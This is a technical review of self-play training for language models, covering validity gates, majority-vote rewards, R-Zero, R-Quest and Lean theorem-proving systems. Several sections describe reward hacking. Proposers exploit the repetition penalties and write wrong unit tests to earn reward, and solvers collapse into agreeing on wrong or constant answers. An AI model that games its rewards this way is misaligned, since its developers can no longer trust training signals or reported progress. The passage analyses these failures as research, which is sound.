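A gate can avoid this drawback when validity can be checked with little computation, as it can for Absolute Zero's programs. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) accepts a multiple-choice question about a video only if exactly one option equals the known answer, the wrong options differ from it and from each other by a minimum amount, and the question does not give the answer away. Neither system needs a model to solve the problem first. Questions in ordinary mathematical language are harder to filter because no simple program can check whether they make sense.

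A gate can also reject an invalid problem before the solver trains on it. Giving the proposer no reward for invalid problems teaches it only gradually not to write them, and the solver may train on them in the meantime.

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the effects of the gate and the reward. Qwen3-4B-Base was both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote a Python function with an input, and the solver had to predict its output. With the gate on, a program could enter training only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, while with the gate off, any response in a readable format could enter.

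They also varied where the rewards came from. The solver's reward was either 1 for matching Python's real output or the share of its 16 attempts that gave the same answer. The proposer always earned 1 − s. The system measured s over eight attempts, against either the real output or an output that the proposer claimed. Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, on Python and on a control language:

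| Gate | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
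| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the control language. In Python, accuracy rose greatly in every run with the gate and fell almost to zero in every run without it. The same difference appeared on two other tests, one where the model had to find an input that produces a given output and one where it had to write code.

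### Two routes to collapse

The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed because they learned to agree on wrong answers. Suppose that 10 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 6 give the right one. Each wrong attempt earns 10/16 and each right one 6/16, so the update makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 agree, every attempt earns 1, so the advantages are zero and the reward can no longer correct the solver. Without the gate, the difference between the agreement reward and the true accuracy rose to about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps.

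With the gate, the agreement reward worked almost as well as a reward based on the real output. This is probably because following the code correctly is a good way for separate attempts to reach the same answer when a program has a definite output, but without one they can agree only through some shared habit.

The solvers whose reward used the real output also collapsed, but for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details such as side effects or the display of decimal numbers. For example, Python can print the same set of words in a different order each time a program runs, so a solver that gives one valid order is marked wrong if the answer key contains another. Pu and colleagues conclude that the reward became uninformative. That would explain why the solver stopped improving, but not fully why its accuracy on ordinary programs fell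 from 0.14 to below 0.01. Training on the bad programs probably also reinforced some habit that ruined its answers on ordinary ones.

The control language separates the two routes. It has 15 operators and two integer variables, and every valid expression has a stable output. For example, `ADD(x, MUL(x, y))` with x = 2 and y = 3 always gives 8. Without the gate, rewarding agreement still led to collapse, but solvers rewarded for the real output stayed near their starting accuracy. The paper's abstract is therefore too strong in claiming that no reward was enough once the gate was removed. However, the control language itself rules out unstable outputs, which is part of what the gate does.

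The improvements in the control language are less certain than the collapses. The test had 150 expressions, so the runs with the gate gained 10 to 15 correct answers. One run without it gained about 7.

Pu and colleagues also report what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, the Python solver collapsed faster with a proposer whose reward used real outputs than with one whose reward used its own claimed outputs. They suggest that the first proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which false agreement was easier to reach. This explanation fits poorly with the other runs. The gate admits only clean programs, yet with the gate on, the solver trained under the same pair of rewards reached 0.67. In the control language, the solver finished at 0.38 when the proposer's reward used real outputs and at 0.18 when it used claimed ones. The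 faster collapse may be real, but its cause is unclear.

### How much a gate can leak

A working gate will usually make some mistakes. Pu and colleagues tested how many it can make by admitting a fixed share, which they call the leak rate, of the programs that failed the check. They used the version with claimed outputs and agreement, which has the least access to the truth.

Even a leak rate of 0.05 affected training. The difference between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on test programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, and was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 0.20. At 0.40, it had fallen to 0.004. (A leak rate of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40 percent of the training problems are bad. If half of the proposals failed the check, about 29 percent of those admitted would be.)

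A developer who watched only the average accuracy on a mixture of tests could miss the collapse. At a leak rate of 0.40, the solver could no longer do the task it was practicing, but its average accuracy was 0.329, slightly higher than the 0.313 before training. The average fell below 0.313 only at a leak rate of 0.70.

Pu and colleagues then trained a model with a strict gate for 150 steps before raising the leak rate to 0.05. Its accuracy kept up with the strict run's until step 400, but was 0.420 against 0.674 at step 450 and 0.481 against 0.686 at step 500. They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even after training has stabilized. But the same leak rate had barely reduced test accuracy when it applied from the start. Either late leaks do more damage than early ones, or results vary a lot between runs, in which case the exact thresholds shouldn't be taken too seriously.

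Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. In the run that used real outputs for both rewards, it learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still supplying new problems. It then improved more slowly by practicing on stored problems, and stopped improving at about step 440. Late in training with the strict gate, only about 0.7 percent of proposals entered the training pool, or about one of the 128 proposed at each step. Loosening the gate didn't increase that number until the solver had already collapsed. Few proposals entered the pool mainly because few were new and at the right difficulty, so admitting invalid ones didn't solve the problem.

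### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues argue that what enters training matters more than how it is rewarded, and that researchers have focused too much on rewards. The Python results strongly support this claim for validity. With the gate on, changing the reward moved accuracy by at most 4 points, while turning the gate off made the solver collapse under every reward they tried.

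But the experiments covered only a narrow range of rewards. The proposer always earned 1 − s, without Absolute Zero's exception for problems that are never solved, so it isn't surprising that removing the gate was disastrous. They don't show what would happen without the gate under PAIRED's reward or SAGE's, which remove the incentive to write such problems. They also used only one small model and two closely related kinds of task, both about predicting the result of a short program.

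*CompassPlay* improved on Absolute Zero while using the same execution checks, which suggests that the reward still makes some difference after a gate has removed the invalid problems. The gains are small compared with a fall from 0.67 to 0.007, but a developer with a working gate has already avoided that fall and has to decide what else to improve.

This kind of gate also can't filter out valid problems that aren't worth solving, such as long multiplication. Similarly, in theorem proving, a proposer can fill the training data with valid theorems from which the solver learns nothing useful.

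## Marking answers in mathematics without an answer key

Most mathematics problems are written in ordinary prose, and neither Python nor a proof checker such as Lean can mark them. Systems that set themselves such problems therefore need another source of answers.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes to mark answers in mathematics. The solver attempts each question several times, and the system treats the most frequent answer as correct. Attempts that match it earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. The proposer doesn't supply the answers because it and the solver usually start as the same model, so there is no reason to trust one's answer over the other's.

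Voting works well when a solver's wrong answers differ from one another. If three of ten attempts are right and the other seven each give a different wrong answer, the vote still picks the right one. But if every wrong attempt gives the same answer, voting can make the result worse. A vote among nine attempts then raises a 60 percent chance of being right to 73 percent, but lowers a 40 percent chance to 27 percent.

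### Three questions with the same vote

Suppose that a solver answers each of these questions ten times:

| Question | The ten answers | Majority-vote label |
|---|---|---|
| What is the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13? | 9 six times, and four different wrong answers | 9, which is correct |
| A shop raises a price by 20 percent, then cuts it by 20 percent. By what percentage has the price fallen overall? | 0 six times, 4 four times | 0, which is wrong |
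| A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its area? | 25 six times, 24 three times, 21 once | 25, but the question has no definite answer |

A 20 percent rise followed by a 20 percent cut lowers the price by 4 percent, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, but six attempts treat the two changes as cancelling out. In the rectangle problem, six attempts treat the rectangle as a square, although its area could be anything up to 25.

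For all three questions, 60% of the attempts agree. R-Zero's reward peaks when half the attempts agree, so the proposer receives 0.8 out of 1 for each question. A split vote can mean that the question is hard, that the solver tends to make a particular mistake, or that the question is missing information, and the proposer receives the same reward in each case.

Training then reinforces whichever answer won the vote, as it did for the solvers rewarded for agreement in the gate experiments. On the price question, this makes 0 more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, as this training continues on a question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. Training on the rectangle question does a different kind of damage by teaching the solver to fill gaps with convenient assumptions.

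### Voting on problems written by people

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) studied voting by itself, without a proposer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems written by people but hid the answers. At each step the model attempted each of 16 problems 32 times and was rewarded for answers that matched the majority. They ran this on three collections of problems and compared it with training on the true answers.

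On two of the collections, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from past AIME competitions, training on answers chosen by voting worked about as well as training on the true answers. Accuracy on other competition problems roughly doubled. On the third collection, 17,398 harder problems from *DAPO*, training started just as well. But accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of what training on the true answers eventually reached, and then collapsed.

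By step 1,200, the model was answering 1 to every problem. It responded to a question about perfect squares with the word "espionage" and a boxed 1. Giving the same answer every time earned the maximum reward, because all 32 attempts agreed. The reward jumped suddenly as the model collapsed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3B model trained by majority vote on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a certain solution needs, the model still correctly worked out 68.4 grams, but gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a question about a spinning wheel. The reward depended only on whether the final answers agreed, and every attempt ended in 0, so every attempt earned full marks.

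The size of the problem set seems to matter. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer for each problem, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model can quickly learn to answer each of 30 problems consistently, after which the reward provides no further training signal. With thousands of new problems, giving the same answer to every problem is an easier way to be consistent. Their model also collapsed on MATH after more than two passes through the data, and *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines on MATH for three other Qwen models.

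Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find using true answers for only 1 percent of the problems.
- They had the original model vote on every problem before training and kept those labels fixed. Accuracy was similar to that of ordinary voting, and training was much more stable.
- They trained on only the easiest third of the *DAPO* problems. This prevented collapse for at least three passes through the data, even when they chose the easy problems by how strongly the model's attempts agreed.

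None of these methods works well with a proposer. Fixed labels from the original model become less useful as the problems get harder, since that model never improves. Training on questions with strong agreement is nearly the opposite of what a difficulty reward encourages. R-Zero's proposer, for example, gets its highest reward when votes are split, which is when the majority answer is least trustworthy.

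Better use of the votes may help. *RESTRAIN* (Yu et al., 2026) adds self-imposed penalties to training on unlabelled data and reports results close to those from training on true answers.

### Self-questioning on narrow topics

Chen and colleagues added a proposer but kept it to one narrow topic at a time. The only input is a prompt that describes the topic, such as word problems with up to two unknowns. For arithmetic and algebra, the solver makes four attempts at each question. The proposer earns 1 if some but not all of the answers match, and 0 if all four match or all four differ.

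For programming, the proposer writes five unit tests with each problem. The solver's reward is the share of tests that its program passes, and the proposer earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. This can reward the proposer for writing an incorrect test. If the solver writes a correct program, the proposer earns nothing when all five tests are right, but earns the full reward when one has the wrong expected output, because the program then passes only four.

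The models had 3 billion parameters, and the table gives the share of test questions they answered correctly:

| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations | Codeforces programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 0.440 | 0.320 |
| Self-play | 0.948 | 0.600 | 0.391 |
| Self-play with a proposer that never learns | 0.934 | 0.563 | 0.343 |
| Reward only for the correct answer format | 0.826 | 0.553 | not tested |

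The multiplication result is good evidence that voting can teach a real skill, although here long multiplication was the goal and not a distraction. For linear equations, rewarding the model only for putting its answer in the right format produced 11 of the 16 points of improvement, so Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the gains reflect better reasoning seems too strong for algebra. All the figures are averages of the best test score in each of three runs, which somewhat overstates the results of every kind of training.

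An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a shared mistake could enter training. After 20 training steps, the proposer asked for 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver worked out that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the four attempts dropped the fraction, the vote would have reinforced a mistake unrelated to the difficulty of the sum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a wrong answer that the model repeatedly agrees on.

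### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, applied the same idea to competition mathematics in general. The proposer, called the "Challenger", and the solver start as separate copies of one model and train in turns. A round goes as follows:

1. The solver's weights stay fixed while the Challenger trains for five steps. For each question it writes, the solver makes ten attempts, and the Challenger earns its reward for a split vote.
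2. The system subtracts a repetition penalty. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU score, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. The penalty is the share of the batch that falls in the question's own group, so a question in a group that makes up 10 percent of the batch loses 0.1.
3. The Challenger's weights then stay fixed while it writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one, which becomes the label.
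4. The solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps.

R-Zero keeps its labels fixed within a round, then uses the newly trained solver to produce labels for the next. This puts it somewhere between two setups tested by Shafayat and colleagues, whose training stayed stable with fixed labels and collapsed when the labels kept changing.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. The 8B version gained 5.5 points, and OctoThinker-3B, a model derived from Llama, gained 2.7. Training the 4B model on human-labelled problems instead gave an average only 0.6 points higher than R-Zero's. Training with R-Zero first and labelled problems afterwards beat training on labelled problems alone by 2.35 points.

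The repetition penalty and the filter both raised the 4B model's mathematics average, which was 45.8 without the penalty and 47.4 without the filter.

The labels got worse in every round, however. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, and in a separate check used Gemini to judge the labels over four. They also tried a version in which one network played both roles:

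| Round | Mathematics average | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini | Mathematics average with one shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 46.5 | not measured | 42% | 43.9 |

The solver's vote became a poorer answer key partly because the questions got harder, as the reward was designed to make them. The solver from the first round got 59 percent of the first round's questions right but only 47 percent of the third round's.

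The shared network did worse from the start, and its labels were only 33 percent correct by the third round. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. If so, using separate networks would partly protect against this, although both copies start with the same tendencies.

The 4B model kept improving through the third round, even though more than half the labels were wrong by then, by Gemini's count. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after one round, when 71 percent of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues conclude that wrong labels aren't the only cause of the decline, and suggest that a loss of variety or a build-up of the model's own biases may also contribute. The comparison is inconclusive, because a smaller model may tolerate fewer wrong labels. The accuracy figures also assume that every question has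 a correct answer, but many of R-Zero's questions did not have one.

### The filter that favours bad questions

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated R-Zero's training on Qwen3-4B-Base and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, check 200 questions from each round. In the first round, 76.5 percent of the questions were valid, meaning that they made sense, could be solved and had an answer that could be marked objectively. By the fifth round, 39.5 percent were valid.

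Among the questions that passed R-Zero's filter in the fifth round, only 27.6 percent were valid. The two percentages imply that a valid question was only about 59 percent as likely to pass as an invalid one. The filter removes questions with very high agreement, which are often clear ones that the solver can answer. It also removes questions with very low agreement, which are often ambiguous, so Huang and colleagues had expected it to improve quality. The filter still raised scores over three rounds in the original experiment, so selecting for difficulty must have brought some benefit that outweighed the loss of valid questions, at least early on.

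Most of the faults were more serious than clumsy wording. In a larger sample from all five rounds, 1,317 of 2,240 questions were invalid. Of the invalid questions, 29 percent contained a contradiction, 27 percent had no solution, 24 percent were ambiguous and 14 percent left out necessary information.

To measure how much harm such questions do, Li, Huang and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. One set also had 507 invalid questions, and the other had versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired while changing their difficulty as little as possible. The model averaged 46.2 in mathematics before training, 46.5 after training on the set with invalid questions, and 49.9 after training on the repaired set, so the invalid questions removed nearly all the benefit of training. A repaired question also has a right answer that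 its label can match, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of clearer questions from that of better labels.

Li, Huang and colleagues measured R-Zero's best average at 49.1, the same as in the original paper, but they scored the untrained 4B model 3.6 points higher. This reduces R-Zero's gain from 6.5 points to 2.9. More than half of the 3.6-point difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, on which the untrained model scored 38 in the original paper and 52 in theirs.

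### Old questions in new words

A proposer can also earn reward by asking the same question again and again. Take these two:

- "Find the sum of the first 20 terms of the sequence that starts at 3 and goes up by 4."
- "Let a₁ = 5 and aₖ₊₁ = aₖ + 7 for k ≥ 1. Compute a₁ + a₂ + … + a₃₀."

Two questions can share hardly any words even though anyone who can solve one can solve the other, and BLEU treats such questions as different. Li, Huang and colleagues found this on a large scale in R-Zero's fifth round, where three types of question made up 59.5 percent of a sample of the training data. BLEU had split the most common type into 22 groups. Splitting a type this way reduces the penalty for repeating it. If one type filled 22 percent of a batch, each question would lose 0.22 of its reward if they were all in one group, but only 0.01 if they were split evenly into 22.

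*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's measured repetition penalty fell during training while actual repetition rose, a problem it calls "diversity illusion". Besides the weakness of BLEU, the paper points out that R-Zero compares questions only within the current batch, so the Challenger can return to a type of question that earned high rewards in an earlier round.

R-Diverse addresses both problems. A coding model first turns each question into a short Python program that solves it, with neutral names in place of words like "apples". A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels produce very similar programs. A second model converts the programs into lists of numbers, which the system compares for similarity. The system also stores questions from all earlier rounds and penalizes a new question if it is too similar to any stored question or to the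 stored collection on average. About 30 percent of the solver's training questions come from this store, so that it doesn't lose earlier skills.

In the original R-Diverse experiments, the 4B model's average score rose to 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, while R-Zero peaked at 49.1 after three. When Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt R-Diverse from its description, it reached 49.8, only 0.7 points above R-Zero. R-Diverse also needs two additional models, so it is less self-contained than R-Zero.

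A model's own tendencies may limit the variety of its questions, even in a system that aims for variety. In *OpenSIR* (2025), training runs that began with three different example problems produced largely overlapping sets of questions. This suggests that the example needn't be chosen carefully, but also that changing it does little to widen the range of questions. The solver didn't seem to become narrower. Its lead over the original model held steady or grew when each had up to 256 attempts at a problem, which would be unlikely if training had only made it more consistent.

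When the questions are written may matter too. Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic questions before training, with instructions to cover a wide range of difficulty. These questions were less varied than those the proposer wrote one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them.

### Teaching the solver to reject questions

R-Quest, a system by Li, Huang and colleagues, deals with both invalid and repeated questions. Before self-play, the solver trains on 1,943 of R-Zero's questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has marked as valid or invalid. The solver gets 1 point for answering a valid question correctly or for answering "INVALID" to an invalid one. It loses 0.5 for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting every question it finds hard.

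During self-play, each new question then goes through these checks:

1. The solver attempts it nine times, with permission to reject it. If u, the share of attempts that reject it, is above one half, the proposer receives ½ − u, which is negative.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others, chosen at random from the same batch. If it judges any of them to be the same type of exercise, the proposer earns nothing. Different numbers or wording don't count as a new type.
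3. If the question passes both checks, the solver makes ten ordinary attempts. The proposer earns s or 1 − s, whichever is smaller, where s is the share that agree with the majority.

The comparison in step 2 allows a type of question to appear occasionally, but the model gains little from that type once it spreads. If a share p of the batch is of the same type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 66 percent when p is 5 percent, 43 percent when p is 10 percent and 6 percent when p is 30 percent.

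The solver keeps practising on the marked questions, which make up 10 percent of its training data in each round. On new questions, it earns reward only for ordinary answers, so it can't gain by learning to reject them. This keeps its judgement of validity tied to labels from outside the loop.

The difference from R-Zero became very large over ten rounds with the 4B model:

| | R-Zero | R-Quest |
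|---|---|---|
| Best mathematics average | 49.1 (round 3) | 51.9 (round 10) |
| Mathematics average in round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Valid questions in round 10 | 49% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct labels on valid questions in round 10 | 2% | 55% |

By the tenth round, R-Zero's solver was far worse than the untrained model, and its votes were almost always wrong, even on questions with a definite answer. R-Quest avoided this, even though its labels were still wrong nearly half the time. The checks don't correct a shared mistake about a valid question, so the price question would pass them and still be labelled 0.

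The validity check contributed more than the repetition check. Training eventually collapsed without the validity check, whereas removing the repetition check made scores decline more gently and left them above the untrained model's. This fits the controlled experiments on gates, where letting in invalid Python tasks ruined the solver regardless of the reward.

By round ten, the solver rejected 86 percent of the invalid questions in a set of 297 kept out of training. Its balanced accuracy of 73 percent implies that it also rejected about 40 percent of the valid ones. Rejecting valid questions wastes only computation if the proposer can write more, though the check may also steer the proposer away from valid questions that look invalid.

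Checking more strictly for repetition had a clearer downside. When Li, Huang and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons to 16, the five most common types fell from 30 to 17 percent of the training questions in the fourth round, but mathematics scores were lower throughout. The researchers suspect that the stricter check removed harder versions of familiar exercises, which the solver still needed. A simple rule against repetition can't separate these harder versions from questions that are merely longer.

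R-Quest also depends on a stronger model more than its self-play stage suggests. GPT-5.6-Sol marked the questions used to train the solver to recognise invalid ones, and later judged what share of R-Quest's own questions were valid. Using the same model for both could make the reported share, 94.5 percent, somewhat too high. This overlap doesn't explain the benchmark scores, and learning to recognise invalid questions raised the untrained model's mathematics average by only 0.9 points before self-play began.

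## Steering problems toward a goal in theorem proving

When a solver writes its proofs in Lean, the compiler checks them, so the solver needs no answer key or vote. A false statement can waste the solver's time, but it can't put a wrong answer into training. However, the compiler doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. "1 + 1 = 2, or 7 is even" is a valid theorem, and a proposer can write endless statements like it at any difficulty.

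*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han et al.) describes a theorem prover as playing "against a set of statements to prove". In later systems, a proposer adds new statements to that set. These systems differ mainly in what the proposer starts from: axioms alone, theorems the solver has already proved, or theorems the solver has failed to prove.

### Starting from the axioms

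*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Minimo, probably the closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics. Minimo starts from random weights and receives only the axioms of one field: propositional logic, the arithmetic of natural numbers, or group theory. A single network both proposes the problems and solves them.

A randomly initialized network would write gibberish, so the system limits each choice to symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement. It then looks for a proof with a tree search like AlphaZero's, choosing from a finite list of legal steps. When the search succeeds, the system measures how unlikely the current network was to produce that proof. In each batch, it labels the tenth of proved statements with the least likely proofs "hard", the half with the most likely proofs "trivial" and the rest "easy".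 The network learns to write statements that match a given label, so the system can prompt it to generate hard ones.

At first the search proves only 10 to 20 percent of the statements, but Minimo also learns from the failures. Suppose the network proposes 2 + 1 = 0. The search can't prove this, but it may prove 2 + 1 = 3 while trying. The system then treats 2 + 1 = 3 as if it had been the goal and trains both roles on it. When Poesia and colleagues switched this step off, the proposer drifted toward easy statements in all three fields.

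They ran five rounds of 200 statements each, and the proofs of the proposed statements got longer:

| Field | Average steps, early and late | Longest proof, early and late |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 → 5.00 | 4 → 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving theorems written by people, which it had never trained on. The tests were 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a tutorial for Lean. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, which requires induction on the right variable.

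But most of the harder statements were simply longer. In group theory, the one with the longest proof was:

If e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))).

Here e is the identity, the element that leaves any other element unchanged when multiplied with it. The extra copies of e therefore drop out, and the conclusion reduces to the assumption, e = (g⁻¹)². The proof takes nine steps but establishes nothing new, which is the same weakness as in long multiplication.

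Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to Minimo's fixed library. Human mathematicians save a result as a lemma and build on it, while Minimo has to prove everything from the axioms. A proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them, so the search soon can't find proofs of deep results. The easiest way left to make a statement harder is then to add symbols.

### Theorems just within reach

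The Self-play Theorem Prover in *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) begins with a language model already trained to write Lean proofs, and it can use Lean's existing library. Its main targets are about 89,000 statements from LeanWorkbook, a collection of ordinary mathematical problems that a language model translated into Lean.

The usual method for a collection of unproved statements is expert iteration, in which the solver attempts every statement, trains on the proofs that Lean accepts, and tries again. It stalls when the remaining statements are too hard. At one point in a version of the experiment that used Isabelle, another proof checker, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at unproved statements succeeded. The solver proved at least 47 percent of the statements the proposer wrote, which gave it far more to learn from.

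A round of STP goes as follows:

1. The proposer (the "conjecturer") receives a theorem that the solver has proved, the proof, and usually a lemma that the proof used. It writes a related theorem.
2. The solver makes 32 attempts at each new theorem and each unproved target. The system limits the number of new theorems so that they take no more attempts than the targets.
3. The solver trains on correct proofs of statements with a solve rate below one half.
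4. The proposer trains on its own theorems that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts, using the given lemma.

Step 4 also has two rules for theorem quality. One is an elegance filter, which divides the length of each theorem's shortest proof by the length of its statement and discards the lowest fifth, because a long statement with a short proof is probably padded. The cutoff is relative, so the filter still discards only a fifth of the theorems even if the proposer pads all of them.

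In Dong and Ma's early experiments, the proposer wrote mostly about algebraic manipulation after several rounds, even when it started from a theorem in number theory. The other rule addresses this drift. For each unproved target, it assigns a share of training weight to the new theorem most similar to that target, as measured by the model's internal representations. A theorem that is the closest match for many targets gets more weight, up to about three times the average, and one that is the closest match for no target gets none.

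Some of the proposer's new theorems are sensible extensions. From 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, it produced (1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1. Others are odd. Given that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, it proposed that the remainder of xⁿ − 1 on division by x − 1 is at most 1, although the original theorem implies it is 0.

After 48 rounds, with 3.6 million new theorems and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook. The previous best, from expert iteration, was about 13 percent. With 3,200 attempts per problem, the final model also solved 65.0 percent of miniF2F, a test of problems at the level of school competitions, compared with 54.9 percent for the best model from the same DeepSeek family. The lead was smaller on ProofNet, which covers university mathematics, at 23.9 percent to 22.0 percent. Part of the miniF2F gain came from adding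 practice problems from both tests to the targets. Without them, and with half as many rounds, the miniF2F score was 61.1 percent.

The 28.5 percent is better than it looks, because many of the targets are false. Dong and Ma checked 20 of the unproved targets by hand and found that 13 could not be proved. One inequality, probably meant for positive numbers, fails when a = −0.5 and b = c = 1. They estimate that a perfect solver could prove between 39 and 69 percent of the collection. The false targets also weaken the steering. The weighting rule pulls the proposer toward unproved statements, and this sample suggests that about two thirds of those left at the end had no proof.

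The drift may not have disappeared either. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) lists unstable training and a tendency to settle on particular topics among the system's remaining problems. STP's proposer isn't given a target when it writes a theorem. It starts from something the solver can already prove, and the targets affect only which of its theorems it later trains on.

*GAR* (Wang et al., 2026) also trained a problem generator and a solver together. With this training, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 25.8 percent of ProofNet problems within 32 attempts, up from 22.6 percent.

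### Variants from a fixed generator

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's Lean system, reached a silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad together with a separate geometry program. For a hard problem, it generates variants and trains on them before trying the original again. The training stays relevant because every variant is derived from the original problem.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposer as a fixed Gemini model. Because the proposer never trains, it can't learn to exploit its reward. It also can't adapt as the solver improves, so its problems may become too easy before the solver is ready for the target.

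### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey and colleagues wanted a proposer that keeps learning without drifting. They asked how many of a fixed set of hard problems self-play can solve if it runs for a very long time. They started with a large collection of machine-translated mathematics, removed easy problems and any whose negation another model could prove, and took 5,000 of the rest. They then used GPT-5 mini to screen for remaining false statements, which left 3,323 targets.

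Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play or SGS, has three roles: a solver, a proposer and a Guide, which judges the proposer's problems. All three start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The Guide gets a little extra training so that it answers in the right format, and its weights then stay fixed. A round goes as follows:

1. For each target that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the target and writes one simpler theorem that should help with it.
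2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on the correct proofs, but only for problems with a solve rate of one half or less.
4. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and scores it.
5. The proposer trains with the reward R_solve × R_guide.

The solver cannot cite the new theorem when it attempts the target. It writes each proof from scratch, so practice can help only by changing the solver's weights.

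R_solve is Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, except that it is also zero for the easiest 30 percent of the batch. For R_guide, the Guide gives three marks: relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. Then

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The highest possible score is 8. Because the two rewards are multiplied together, a theorem with a zero in either earns nothing, however well it does in the other.

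These invented examples show how the reward works before the system rescales it within each batch. None of the theorems has redundant assumptions:

| New theorem | Solve rate | R_solve | Relevance | Complexity | R_guide | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful lemma, hard | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Useful lemma, easier | 5 of 8 | 0.375 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Tidy but unrelated theorem | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
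| Long list of "or" clauses | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The formula penalizes untidy theorems much more than irrelevant ones. A clean theorem with no connection to the target still gets half of the Guide's points, and if it is hard enough, it can earn more than an easier lemma that would help. But the proposer is given the target, so it is less likely to propose an unrelated theorem.

### How much it solved

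The main run lasted more than 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning on the targets alone, using the best of three training methods they tried. They counted a target as solved once the solver had proved it at any point, and fitted a curve to the share solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the number of attempts generated so far, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the curve is halfway up, and B sets how steeply it rises. A is the asymptote, the share the method would solve if it ran forever and the curve stayed accurate.

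The fitted asymptote for SGS was 67.1 percent, 7 points above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. SGS passed the reinforcement learning asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds, so its advantage doesn't depend only on extrapolation. When Bailey and colleagues ran SGS and STP on the same targets, SGS overtook STP after about a million attempts.

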